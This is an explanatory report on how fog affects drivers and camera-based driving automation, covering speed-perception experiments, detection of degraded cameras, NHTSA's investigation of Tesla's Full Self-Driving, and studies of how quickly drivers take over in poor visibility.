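Fog also affects how fast drivers think the car is moving, but researchers have disagreed about whether it makes them underestimate or overestimate their speed. In 1998, Snowden and colleagues reported that people in a driving simulator underestimated their speed as the scene became foggier, and drove faster as a result. Culham (2012) recounts in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* that this became a widely accepted explanation of why driving in fog is so dangerous.

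In *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012), Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated fog differently. Earlier experiments had lowered contrast equally across the whole picture, but real fog leaves the road beside the car fairly clear and hides what is far away. Pretto and colleagues tested both versions, with the same overall loss of contrast in each.

In one experiment, 12 experienced drivers watched pairs of moving road scenes and judged which was faster. Severe, realistic fog made a scene look faster than it was. On average, a foggy scene moving at 42 km/h looked as fast as a clear one moving at 65 km/h. When the researchers instead reduced contrast evenly across the scene, it had to move at about 95 km/h to look as fast as the clear one.

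Ten other drivers then tried to hold speeds they had practised in clear conditions. They averaged 85 km/h in clear air, 71 km/h in severe realistic fog and 101 km/h with an equally severe but uniform loss of contrast.

Pretto and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of the view stays clear. In fog, the clearest part is the nearby road, which streams past at the edges of vision. To test this, they created an "anti-fog" that hid nearby objects and left distant ones clear. When asked to drive at 60 km/h, ten drivers averaged 53 km/h in ordinary fog and 104 km/h in anti-fog.

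So the two sets of results are compatible, and the older one still applies to driving because an even loss of contrast resembles the view through a misted or dirty windscreen. A driver with condensation on the glass may feel they are moving more slowly than they are, while fog outside makes them feel they are moving faster. On a cold morning, both can happen at once. The experiments were small and used simulated roads with bare grass at the sides, so drivers had no trees or buildings to help them judge speed.

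They also do not show that people drive safely in fog. The participants were trying to match a speed they had learned, not to choose one that would let them stop. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* lists excessive speed and short following distances as the two dangerous behaviours that become more common in fog. It also describes people overestimating distances, which could explain the short gaps, because a driver who thinks the lorry ahead is further away than it is will feel comfortable following too closely.

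The evidence is less consistent on whether poor contrast makes it harder to tell two speeds apart. According to *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired*, one simulator study found that it did, while a more sophisticated one found that people could tell speeds apart as well as before, even though they misjudged the speeds themselves. In the first experiment by Pretto and colleagues, people got worse at telling speeds apart when contrast was reduced uniformly, but not in realistic fog.

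All of these drivers were judging scenes or working the pedal themselves. With automation on, the car holds its speed whatever the driver feels. If the same illusions occur, a supervisor in fog might feel that the car is going too fast and step in early, which would do little harm. The same speed would feel comfortable behind a misted windscreen. The supervisor can correct that error by checking the speedometer, but an ordinary car has no dial for checking the distance to the lorry ahead.

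### Why some failures are easier to predict

A driver's mental model is their idea of what the system can and cannot do, and why. In bad weather, the useful part of this model is a sense of where the system stops working. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong. They argue that people learn this boundary more easily if it is simple and consistent.

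In one medical example, a system errs for young patients with low blood pressure. Its error boundary is simple because two facts describe it. The boundary would be more complex if the system also erred for older patients with high blood pressure. The boundary is consistent if the system fails for every patient in the group and for nobody else. If the system gets 10% of that group right, a doctor who knows the rule perfectly will still sometimes be surprised.

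Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with an online game. Players watched objects pass along a production line while an AI system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong. Rejecting it neither earned nor lost money, so accepting made sense only if a player thought Marvin was at least 80% likely to be right. Players could learn when Marvin failed, but not how to spot defects themselves.

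Players improved on average as the game went on. One player, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to act on the full rule. Players scored better when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all the errors than when it took two combinations. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features.

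The same reasoning suggests which camera failures a driver could learn to predict. The rule "It stops working when snow covers the camera" is simple and fairly consistent. Failures in fog are less simple and less consistent, because detection depends on the fog's density and on the object's size and colour. A driver could see the system detect ten dark cars in mist and then miss a pale lorry.

Some failures will look random even if they follow a strict rule, because the driver cannot see what causes them. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the information available to the person and to the machine. For example, a side camera might miss vehicles whenever a drop of water covers the middle of its lens. A driver who cannot see the drop would notice only that the car sometimes detects vehicles in rain and sometimes misses them.

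Learning was easier in the game than it is on the road, because players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. The game also involved coloured shapes rather than driving. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people working with a system.

For *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues asked 42 students to anticipate failures in fog and snow. The students watched videos of an automated car approaching hazards, such as a broken-down lorry. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. Every failure happened in bad weather, but so did three of the successes.

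Students who had first watched ten successes predicted the outcome correctly more often than those who had first watched ten failures. They were not necessarily better at reading the weather, because the car succeeded in 70% to 95% of the test videos, and someone who ignored the fog and never took over would have scored just as high. The study was about trust, and it does not show how well people can pick out the foggy scenes in which the car will fail.

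Hopkins's own experiment compared failures with and without an external cue more directly, though the cue was a junction, not weather. In a simulator, 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used a Level 2 system followed another car at 50 mph with one. They first learned the system's limits and took a quiz on them, including that lane keeping works less well in poor weather and where lane markings change quickly. While the car drove, they kept their hands off the wheel and could earn money by matching phrases on a tablet.

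In the predictable failure, the car followed the white edge line into a right-turn lane at a junction instead of going straight on. There was a road sign 184 metres before the junction, about eight seconds away, and the traffic light and buildings stood out in an otherwise rural landscape. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason. Each driver experienced both kinds of failure in drives without a warning display.

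The cue helped drivers prepare. They put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner, on average, when the failure was predictable. About a third had their hands on the wheel before the failure at the junction, compared with almost nobody on the straight road. They also used the tablet 36% less in the 30 seconds before the predictable failure.

But the cue did not make drivers take over significantly sooner. Only about one driver in nine switched off the lane keeping before the car turned into the wrong lane. The others waited until the car made this mistake, including most of those who already had their hands on the wheel.

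Hopkins suggests that the drivers could safely wait. Nothing at the junction threatened a crash, and they knew this because they had already experienced both kinds of failure in training. They also drove the same route twice, so some may have remembered the junction rather than read the signs. Waiting would be far riskier if fog hid a lorry, and if the system missed it, the steering would not jerk to show the driver when to take over. Hopkins advises training drivers to take over as soon as they put their hands on the wheel or see a possible failure in the distance.

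## How well does the system detect that its cameras are degraded?

A driver who doesn't notice the fog, or doesn't connect it with the cameras, may still get a warning if the car detects the problem itself. Degradation detection software checks whether the camera images are still clear enough and alerts the driver if they aren't. This is difficult because the software often has only the images to go on, and an image in which fog hides a lorry can look much like one of an empty road on a grey day.

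### Ways of detecting a degraded camera

Mud on a lens is one of the easier problems to detect because it stays in place while the car moves. Most of the rest of the picture changes from frame to frame, so software can flag a patch that hasn't changed for several seconds. However, clear sky and an unlit road at night hardly change either. To tell them apart from dirt, engineers can train a neural network on images that people have labelled as clean, muddy, wet or frosted. The network divides each picture into tiles and estimates the probability that each tile is blocked.

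Water and condensation are harder to detect because the scene still moves behind them. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, describes condensation forming between the lens and the outer cover of Tesla's cameras. According to the article, the software sometimes fails to detect the condensation, and the driver would find out only by looking at the camera feeds. The article gives no figure for how often this happens.

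Fog leaves no patch to find, but it obeys Koschmieder's law, and software can apply that law in reverse. The difference in brightness between a white lane marking and the asphalt beside it shrinks with distance by the factor exp(−βd). If the difference is D1 at distance d1 and D2 at a longer distance d2, then:

β = ln(D1 / D2) / (d2 − d1)

The original whiteness of the paint cancels out, provided it is the same at both distances. If a marking is 40 units brighter than the road at 20 metres and 22 units brighter at 40 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 100 metres. But if wear had reduced the farther marking's brightness difference to 70% of the nearer one's, the method would estimate a visibility of about 170 metres even in clear air, and might trigger a false fog warning.

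Such an estimate also covers only the air between the car and the markings, so it does not reveal a fog bank that starts 300 metres further on, which a driver can see in daylight.

The system can also monitor the detector's confidence scores. If cars that usually score 0.9 now score 0.6, something has probably changed. But this check overlooks objects the detector misses, as in Mehra and colleagues' glare images, and an empty road produces no scores. On an empty road, the distance over which the software can trace the lane is a better clue. If it normally follows the markings for 80 metres and now loses them at 30, the range has shrunk.

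Engineers can also run several networks on the same image and compare their outputs. If three of five detect a lorry and two do not, the image is probably difficult. But networks trained on similar images tend to fail on the same things, so in dense fog all five may miss the lorry without any disagreement between their outputs.

The software can look for failures by comparing a single network's outputs over time. A lorry 40 metres ahead cannot vanish between one frame and the next, so if the detector stops detecting it and nothing has moved in front of it, that is evidence of a failure. This check works only for objects that the detector has already found, so it misses the failure when a car drives into fog and never detects the lorry.

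The most direct method is to train a second network to predict the detector's mistakes. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, record where it missed something, and train the second network to recognise similar images. Its output is more useful to the supervisor than a fog reading, because the same fog hides some objects and not others. However, a good detector makes few mistakes to learn from, and updating it changes which mistakes it makes. In thick fog, the people labelling the images may also miss the pedestrians that the detector missed, so those mistakes go unrecorded.

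### Choosing when to alert

Each of these methods produces a number, such as a visibility estimate or the probability that the object detector is missing objects. Someone then has to choose the value at which the driver gets an alert. If dangerous degradation is rare, even an accurate method will mostly raise false alarms.

If the cameras are dangerously degraded for 1 minute in every 1,000, then 100,000 minutes of driving (about 1,670 hours) would include 100 bad minutes and 99,900 good ones. A detector that catches 95% of the bad minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones would give 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alerts would be correct, and the driver would get a false one about every 100 minutes.

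Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more degradation. The three settings below are invented, but any detector has a similar trade-off.

| Setting | Bad minutes with an alert | Bad minutes without one | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% hits, 1% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| 85% hits, 0.2% false alarms | 85 | 15 | 200 | 30% |
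| 70% hits, 0.05% false alarms | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |

If a manufacturer chooses the setting in the bottom row, the car gives fewer alerts and drivers are more likely to believe them, but it has six times as many silent failures as with the setting in the top row.

The 9% figure averages over all weather, but a driver usually knows what the weather is. On a foggy morning, the cameras might be dangerously degraded for 1 minute in 5. With the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, about 96% of alerts would then be right. The share would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because borderline mist must cause more false alarms than sunshine does, but an alert in fog is still far more likely to be right than one in clear weather.

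The lack of an alert is less reassuring in fog, when a driver would most like to rely on it. Averaged over all weather, the cameras have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being degraded during a minute without an alert. On the foggy morning, that chance is about 1 in 80.

Hit rates also leave out timing. A test can count an alert as a hit even if it comes half a second before a crash. Some delay is built in to prevent false alerts. If software checks 30 images a second and misjudges 1% of them, it produces 18 false readings a minute. It can avoid reacting to these by waiting until many images in a row are judged bad. Waiting for three seconds of bad images would remove most isolated errors, but a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

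### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The fullest public account of degradation detection in production cars comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies only on cameras, by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. As part of that change, it developed a system to detect camera degradation and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

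NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in one of the crashes. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one of those reports alleged an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It issued two summaries that day, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One closed the preliminary evaluation and the other opened the engineering analysis. The estimated number of cars rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, covering models built from 2016 to 2026. The case was now based on nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

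NHTSA wrote that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency names glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog and dust. FSD also did not respond correctly to the road.

Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar environments, where the system again failed to detect the degradation or gave the driver too little time to react. In each crash, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check for objects that vanish between frames might have caught the cases where FSD lost track of the vehicle, but it would not have caught those where FSD never detected it.

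NHTSA did not learn of any of the nine crashes from owners' complaints. Tesla supplied two, and the other seven came from media reports or from the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. NHTSA believes that such crashes could have been under-reported for part of the period, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying them consistently.

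The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. This timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, though the agency does not give Tesla's reason in its summaries. According to the summaries, in March 2026 the agency still lacked information on when Tesla had released the update and which cars had it.

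Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them. An earlier alert might have helped the driver brake, or it might still have come too late. Tesla identified no such effect for the other six crashes. NHTSA is concerned about the system both before and after the update, and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

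These documents are good evidence that FSD's degradation detection can fail in ordinary fog and glare, but not of how often it does. The agency selected cases in which a car had crashed. If FSD alerted a driver in time and the driver took over, there was no crash to report. Without a count of these successful alerts, nobody can calculate a hit rate, and nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are little help in estimating the risk of a single drive in fog.

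The agency has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. Electrek reports that the agency typically finishes one within 18 months, which would be around September 2027.

### What the regulator asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, which is more specific than either summary about what might have gone wrong. Questions in such a letter are not findings, but their wording often reveals facts that the agency already has from Tesla.

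The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), excludes conditions that a car can handle by itself. Wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure control with some bright light. The investigation covers the rest, chiefly glare, fog and dust, so it provides little information about a drop of water on an unwiped side camera.

According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes also indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for averting a crash. A driver who didn't know FSD was impaired lacked a usable sign of trouble, while one who didn't know they were responsible might have noticed the fog and still waited for the car to brake.

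NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view has become obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. If recognition took two seconds and the alert one more, a car at 108 km/h would travel 90 metres before the driver was alerted. The agency also asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear air.

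#### A quieter alert

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The letter treats the change as fact and asks why Tesla made it, and for any testing of how it affects safety and drivers' ability to respond.

A quieter alert could be better if most alerts are false, as in the first row of the table. A red light and a chime every 100 minutes would annoy drivers, who would learn to ignore them. But drivers can easily miss a yellow message on a screen while watching the road. They can hear a chime wherever they are looking. Which effect is larger depends on how many of Tesla's alerts are false and how drivers respond to them.

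The agency has asked Tesla for the numbers that would help to settle this. For each of two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", Tesla must give the counts of true and false positives and true and false negatives, the threshold, and the dates and reasons for any adjustments. It must also state how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. These example counts may matter as much as the error counts, because a classifier can score very well on a large test set that contains hardly any fog. The agency's letter itself contains no figures.

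#### False braking

Another request covers updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause in poor visibility. Tesla must describe any trade-offs, including changes in how many real objects the system misses.

The detector has the same threshold problem. Suppose glare off a wet road produces a false obstacle with a score of 0.55, and a real pedestrian in the same glare scores 0.58. Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 stops the phantom braking but also makes the system miss the pedestrian. Drivers would notice the smoother ride immediately and might think the car had become better at handling glare. Better training can reduce both false detections and missed ones, and the agency asks which technique Tesla used in each update.

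#### "Radar Saves Us"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA says it appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of detecting objects by camera alone. The agency now wants the related test records and internal messages.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detected things that cameras missed. This is a guess from the title, and Electrek acknowledges that it doesn't know what the document says. The document could just as easily describe a handful of incidents as a systematic comparison. If it contains test results for fog or glare, it could show what Tesla knew about the cameras' limits and when, which would matter more to the investigation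 than the title.

#### Statements about the weather

The letter lists 15 public statements, with questions about whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. Several concern driving conditions. Tesla wrote on X that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", in reply to a video of the system in use in poor visibility. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also said that the system is not limited to select highways or specific conditions.

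The first two could be true in a narrow sense, because a car can hold its lane while missing a stopped lorry ahead. The letter also asks Tesla how well its customers understand what FSD can do in reduced visibility. It does not measure whether the posts affected what drivers believed.

Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, had raised a related concern earlier, in a partly redacted 2025 email in the same investigation file. She objected to an FSD feature that might encourage drowsy or impaired drivers to use the system. The email was not about weather, but it cited an August 2025 statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention", and that attention is the only protection left if the degradation detection fails in fog.

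### Tesla's account

Tesla's main technical approach to glare is what it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company described it in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates camera degradation in glare.

Each pixel in an ordinary camera sensor builds up a charge in proportion to the number of photons that strike it. A processor usually turns these readings into a picture for human eyes, and this can discard small differences in very bright areas. "Direct photon counting" probably means giving the neural network the raw readings instead. This could help when stray sunlight washes out a pedestrian. In the earlier example, the background rose from 100 to 400 units of brightness, but the pedestrian was still 40 units darker, and the raw readings would preserve that difference.

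They would also contain more noise. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by about its square root, so if the units were photons, the variation in the background would double from 10 to 20. Where the sun saturates the pixels completely, no difference remains to preserve. For these reasons, "reduces" would be easier to accept than "eliminates". NHTSA has asked for the test results, a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

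In messages to Electrek, Musk also defended Tesla's decision to use cameras alone. He agreed that adding high-resolution radar would be better, but wrote that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so removing it made the cars safer. Electrek disputes that high-resolution radar was unavailable and had pointed him to existing high-definition models. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers had reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and lead to crashes, and Musk overruled them.

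NHTSA originally wanted all of Tesla's answers by 12 August 2026. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, after Tesla asked for six more weeks to find and compile the material. The eight include the answers on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", false braking and the crashes. The original deadline still applied to the rest, including those on the quieter alert, the classifiers' error counts and the public statements. Companies can ask the agency to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential, so the public may never see the error counts.

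UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, which relays a report by Electrek, lists improvements in recognising road signs, small animals, debris, potholes and deep puddles, but not fog or glare. The new version also monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its higher-speed driving profiles, which could make a driver slower to notice fog that the software has missed.

Tesla credits a new part of the network with a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention metric", but has not published the underlying numbers. Even if the figure is right, it may not apply to bad weather. Suppose drivers had to make 1,000 critical interventions over some distance, 10 of them in fog. A 25-fold improvement would cut the total to 40, which could still include all 10 in fog.

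## How quickly and how well do people take over in poor visibility?

An alert about degraded cameras helps only if the driver has time to act on it. Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Many count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or a pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

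*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Urgency explains some of this range, because people tend to take longer when they have more time. Even in the same situation, most drivers respond within a few seconds but a few take much longer, so a system designed around the average would give the slowest drivers too little time.

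After the first input, the driver still has to work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and complete the manoeuvre. Experimenters often allow 7 seconds for the whole process, and recommendations from the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, those recommendations leave 6 seconds after the first input, more than twice the time drivers take to make it. Fog could delay the first input or slow the steps after it.

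### An obstacle hidden in the fog

In *Investigation of older driver's take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) measured both stages in a driving simulator. They recruited 76 drivers, 37 aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. For one minute, the car drove itself while the driver read aloud from a tablet. A recorded voice and a red message then told the driver to take over, because a stationary car was blocking the lane 20 seconds ahead. Some participants drove on a city road at 30 mph (48 km/h) and others on a motorway at 60 mph (97 km/h). Everyone drove in clear weather, heavy rain, heavy snow and thick fog, in random order.

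Fog hardly affected drivers' first reaction. On average, they had their eyes on the road, their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals after 2.52 seconds in clear weather and 2.65 seconds in fog. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than 4 metres of travel on the motorway.

The overall effect of weather on takeover time was not significant (p = 0.131), although the paper's abstract reports that snow and fog also lengthened it. Younger drivers took longer to take over in fog (4.2 seconds) than in clear weather (3.1 seconds), while older drivers took about 4.4 seconds in both.

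The large difference came later, when drivers signalled to change lane after 8.8 seconds in clear weather and 18.8 seconds in fog. Li and colleagues suggest that drivers were more cautious in bad weather, but think the more important reason was that drivers couldn't see the stationary car until they were close to it.

Simple arithmetic supports them. On the motorway, the warning came when the obstacle was 536 metres away. With 100 metres of visibility, a car that kept its speed would travel for about 16 seconds, covering 436 metres, before the driver could see the obstacle. The table gives the same calculation for each kind of weather, next to the average time at which the motorway drivers signalled.

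| Weather | Visibility | Obstacle comes into view, at constant speed | Driver signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | At once | 8.8 s |
| Heavy rain | 400 m | 5.1 s | 12.3 s |
| Heavy snow | 200 m | 12.5 s | 18.6 s |
| Thick fog | 100 m | 16.3 s | 21.0 s |

The later the obstacle came into view, the later drivers signalled. The fog figure also exceeds the 20 seconds a car at constant speed would have taken to reach the obstacle, so some drivers must have slowed down while they looked for it.

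If visibility explains the delays, heavy rain should have caused little delay on the city road, because the obstacle was only 268 metres away at the time of the warning and visibility was 400 metres. The paper's city averages for rain, snow and fog are nearly identical to its overall averages, apparently by mistake, but the city delay can be estimated from the overall and motorway figures. If half the participants drove on each road, the city drivers signalled after about 9.4 seconds in rain, compared with 8.75 in clear weather. On the motorway, where the same rain hid the obstacle at first, it added 3.5 seconds.

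Drivers who saw the obstacle late also avoided it less safely. They steered less steadily and braked or swerved harder. When the car had completely left the blocked lane, the average time to collision (the time left before impact if speed and path do not change) was 9.4 seconds in clear weather and 2.8 seconds in fog. Li and colleagues counted 50 collisions or critical encounters, defined as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, in the 76 fog drives. They counted 23 in snow and two in clear weather and rain combined. The count does not separate near misses from crashes.

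Older and younger drivers did about equally badly in fog, with 26 and 23 events respectively in the paper's age totals (its breakdown by road gives 24 for the younger group). In snow, the older group had 17 events and the younger group had 6. Older drivers had moved their hands and feet about as quickly in snow as in clear weather, so the speed of their first reactions did not indicate the problems that followed.

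The simulated car kept driving at 60 mph in 100 metres of visibility until someone intervened, and the simulator did not model how rain and snow affect the road surface. There would have been fewer near misses if the car had slowed down in fog, and more if the road had been slippery.

### A car the driver can already see

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) found no significant effect of fog. In a simulator, 30 drivers watched videos while the car followed another vehicle at 80 km/h, either in clear weather or in fog with 140 metres of visibility. When the takeover request came, the vehicle ahead kept its speed, braked moderately or braked hard. Each driver experienced 18 combinations of weather, following distance and braking.

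Drivers pressed the button for manual control after 3.10 seconds in clear weather and 3.15 in fog. They then took another 4.07 seconds in clear weather, and 3.71 in fog, to make a deliberate input. Fog did not significantly change the risk of a close call either, but a longer following distance reduced it. When the other vehicle braked, the odds of a time to collision below 1.5 seconds were about a fifth as high at a gap of four seconds as at two.

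Peng and colleagues point out that their fog never hid the vehicle ahead, which was between 44 and 89 metres away when the request came. If the simulated fog followed Koschmieder's law, a dark car 89 metres away would have kept about 15% of its contrast, three times the usual threshold for visibility. Its brake lights would have been even easier to see. A driver looking up from the video could therefore find the hazard immediately in either kind of weather.

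The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a significant overall effect of weather on the time to the first deliberate input. Their results differ on what drivers did next, which is when a hidden obstacle should matter. But Peng and colleagues also used lighter fog, a lower speed than on Li's motorway and no drivers over 51, and their participants already knew the simulator. A cleaner test would use the same obstacle at the same distance and vary only whether the fog hid it. The comparison between rain in the city and rain on the motorway comes closest.

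One result suggests that fog may have affected judgement even when the car ahead was visible. When that car braked moderately from a gap of three or four seconds, more drivers accelerated in fog than in clear weather. Peng and colleagues think these drivers may have misjudged the distance. The overall effect of fog on the choice of response was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068), so it may have been chance.

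Lin and Chen also varied visibility and urgency in a 2024 simulator study of takeovers behind another vehicle. The result of any such study should depend on whether visibility exceeds the gap to the vehicle ahead, which readers can't tell from the word "fog" in a title.

The kind of hazard matters in good visibility too. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers responded to a spoken takeover request. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car blocking a lane. Manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more. The type of hazard made more difference than whether drivers had been chatting, doing a memory task or doing nothing beforehand. A stationary car is probably one of the simpler hazards to meet in fog, because it stays where the driver first saw it.

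### These cars already knew about the hazard

The participants in these experiments responded when the car told them to take over, so they did not have to recognise that a camera was failing.

Li's simulated car detected an obstacle 536 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility. The illustrative camera detector from earlier, which needs 20% of an object's original contrast, would detect a dark car in that fog from 54 metres. To give a 20-second warning, the car would need another source of information, such as a message from a vehicle further ahead. With a camera alone, the driver would most likely get no such warning and keep reading.

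At the longest gap in Peng's experiment, too, a dark car with 15% of its contrast left would be visible to the driver but not to that detector. The simulated automation still followed the car perfectly because the simulator supplied every vehicle's position. A real system in these conditions might lose track of the vehicle ahead and speed up.

Both experiments are therefore good evidence of how people take over in fog when the system announces its limit, though the results are probably optimistic even for that case. Neither measured how long people take to realise that a system has stopped detecting things when it gives no warning. The participants were also reading or watching videos, as Level 3 permits. A Level 2 driver has the advantage that they should already be watching the road, but they have no signal to prompt a takeover.

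### When no warning comes

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied silent steering failures. Twenty people aged 20 to 32 supervised a simulated car on a bend at about 18 mph (29 km/h). At some point in each 15-second trial, a steering fault made the car start to drift towards the edge of the road. The car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds in the most severe failures and in almost 20 seconds in the mildest. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

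They responded later to milder failures. If F is the time in seconds before the car would leave the road, the time that remained when the average driver took over was roughly:

0.33 + 0.36 × F

With 2.2 seconds available, drivers took over after about 1.1 seconds and had 1.1 seconds left. With 7.1 seconds available, they took over after about 4.2 seconds and had 2.9 seconds left. Each extra second available therefore added only about a third of a second to the time left, because drivers spent the rest noticing the drift or waiting. Mole and colleagues suggest that people add up small signs of error over time and act when the total is large enough.

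Reaction times also varied more within each person than between people. Someone who caught one failure quickly might be slow to catch the next, which makes it hard to select or certify fast supervisors. Listening for target letters in a stream of speech reduced the remaining time by about 0.1 seconds and made the first steering correction about 12% weaker.

The drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But each of them completed 192 trials, expected the steering to fail and had no traffic to watch. To see what might happen under less favourable conditions, Mole and colleagues used their results to simulate a car that stops turning on an ordinary motorway or rural bend. They estimated that the car would leave its lane in roughly one failure in a hundred, which they regard as a lower bound. When they added a delay of one second, which is about how much slower people are at a takeover they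 haven't experienced before, the car left its lane in more than three quarters of failures.

These drivers could see the edges of the road throughout as the car drifted towards them. When a car has missed a lorry in fog, the equivalent sign is the gap to the lorry closing too fast, which the driver can't see until the lorry appears. Mole and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed silently, and drivers took longer to brake than when driving manually. As with the steering, they took longest when the failure was least urgent.

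Seeing a hazard does not always lead drivers to take over in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it. They had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

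Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers, who had noticed the object, wrongly expected the car to act. Half an hour of faultless driving may have taught them to expect this. The experiment shows that a driver can meet every requirement that a hand or eye sensor can check and still not brake. It did not test the effects of weather, and hitting a bag is less alarming than hitting a lorry, so 28% is not an estimate of how many people would crash in fog.

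In fog, such a driver would have less time to change their mind. On a clear day, the driver can watch an obstacle get closer for several seconds and gradually come to doubt that the car will respond to it. In fog, the obstacle appears when it is already close. Its sudden appearance might make the danger more obvious and speed up the driver's reaction, but the experiments described here did not test this.

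### Takeovers on real roads

*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that crashing in its simulator experiments had no consequences. It also warns that drivers may react more slowly on real roads, because they go much longer between interventions there and because some participants in the experiments could roughly predict when the next takeover would be.

Other evidence points the opposite way. From 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported from real vehicles, Liang and colleagues calculate a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from published experiments. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found shorter takeover times in the most realistic simulators than in simpler ones. But the people in real test vehicles may have been watching the road for a fault, while many participants in experiments were busy with a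 tablet. Correcting a simulator result by a fixed number of seconds in either direction would therefore be unwise.

The best recent evidence from ordinary driving concerns what happens after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 recordings of real takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems, then selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following traffic, rather than taking over to turn or stop at a red light. They organise their analysis by traffic situation, not by weather.

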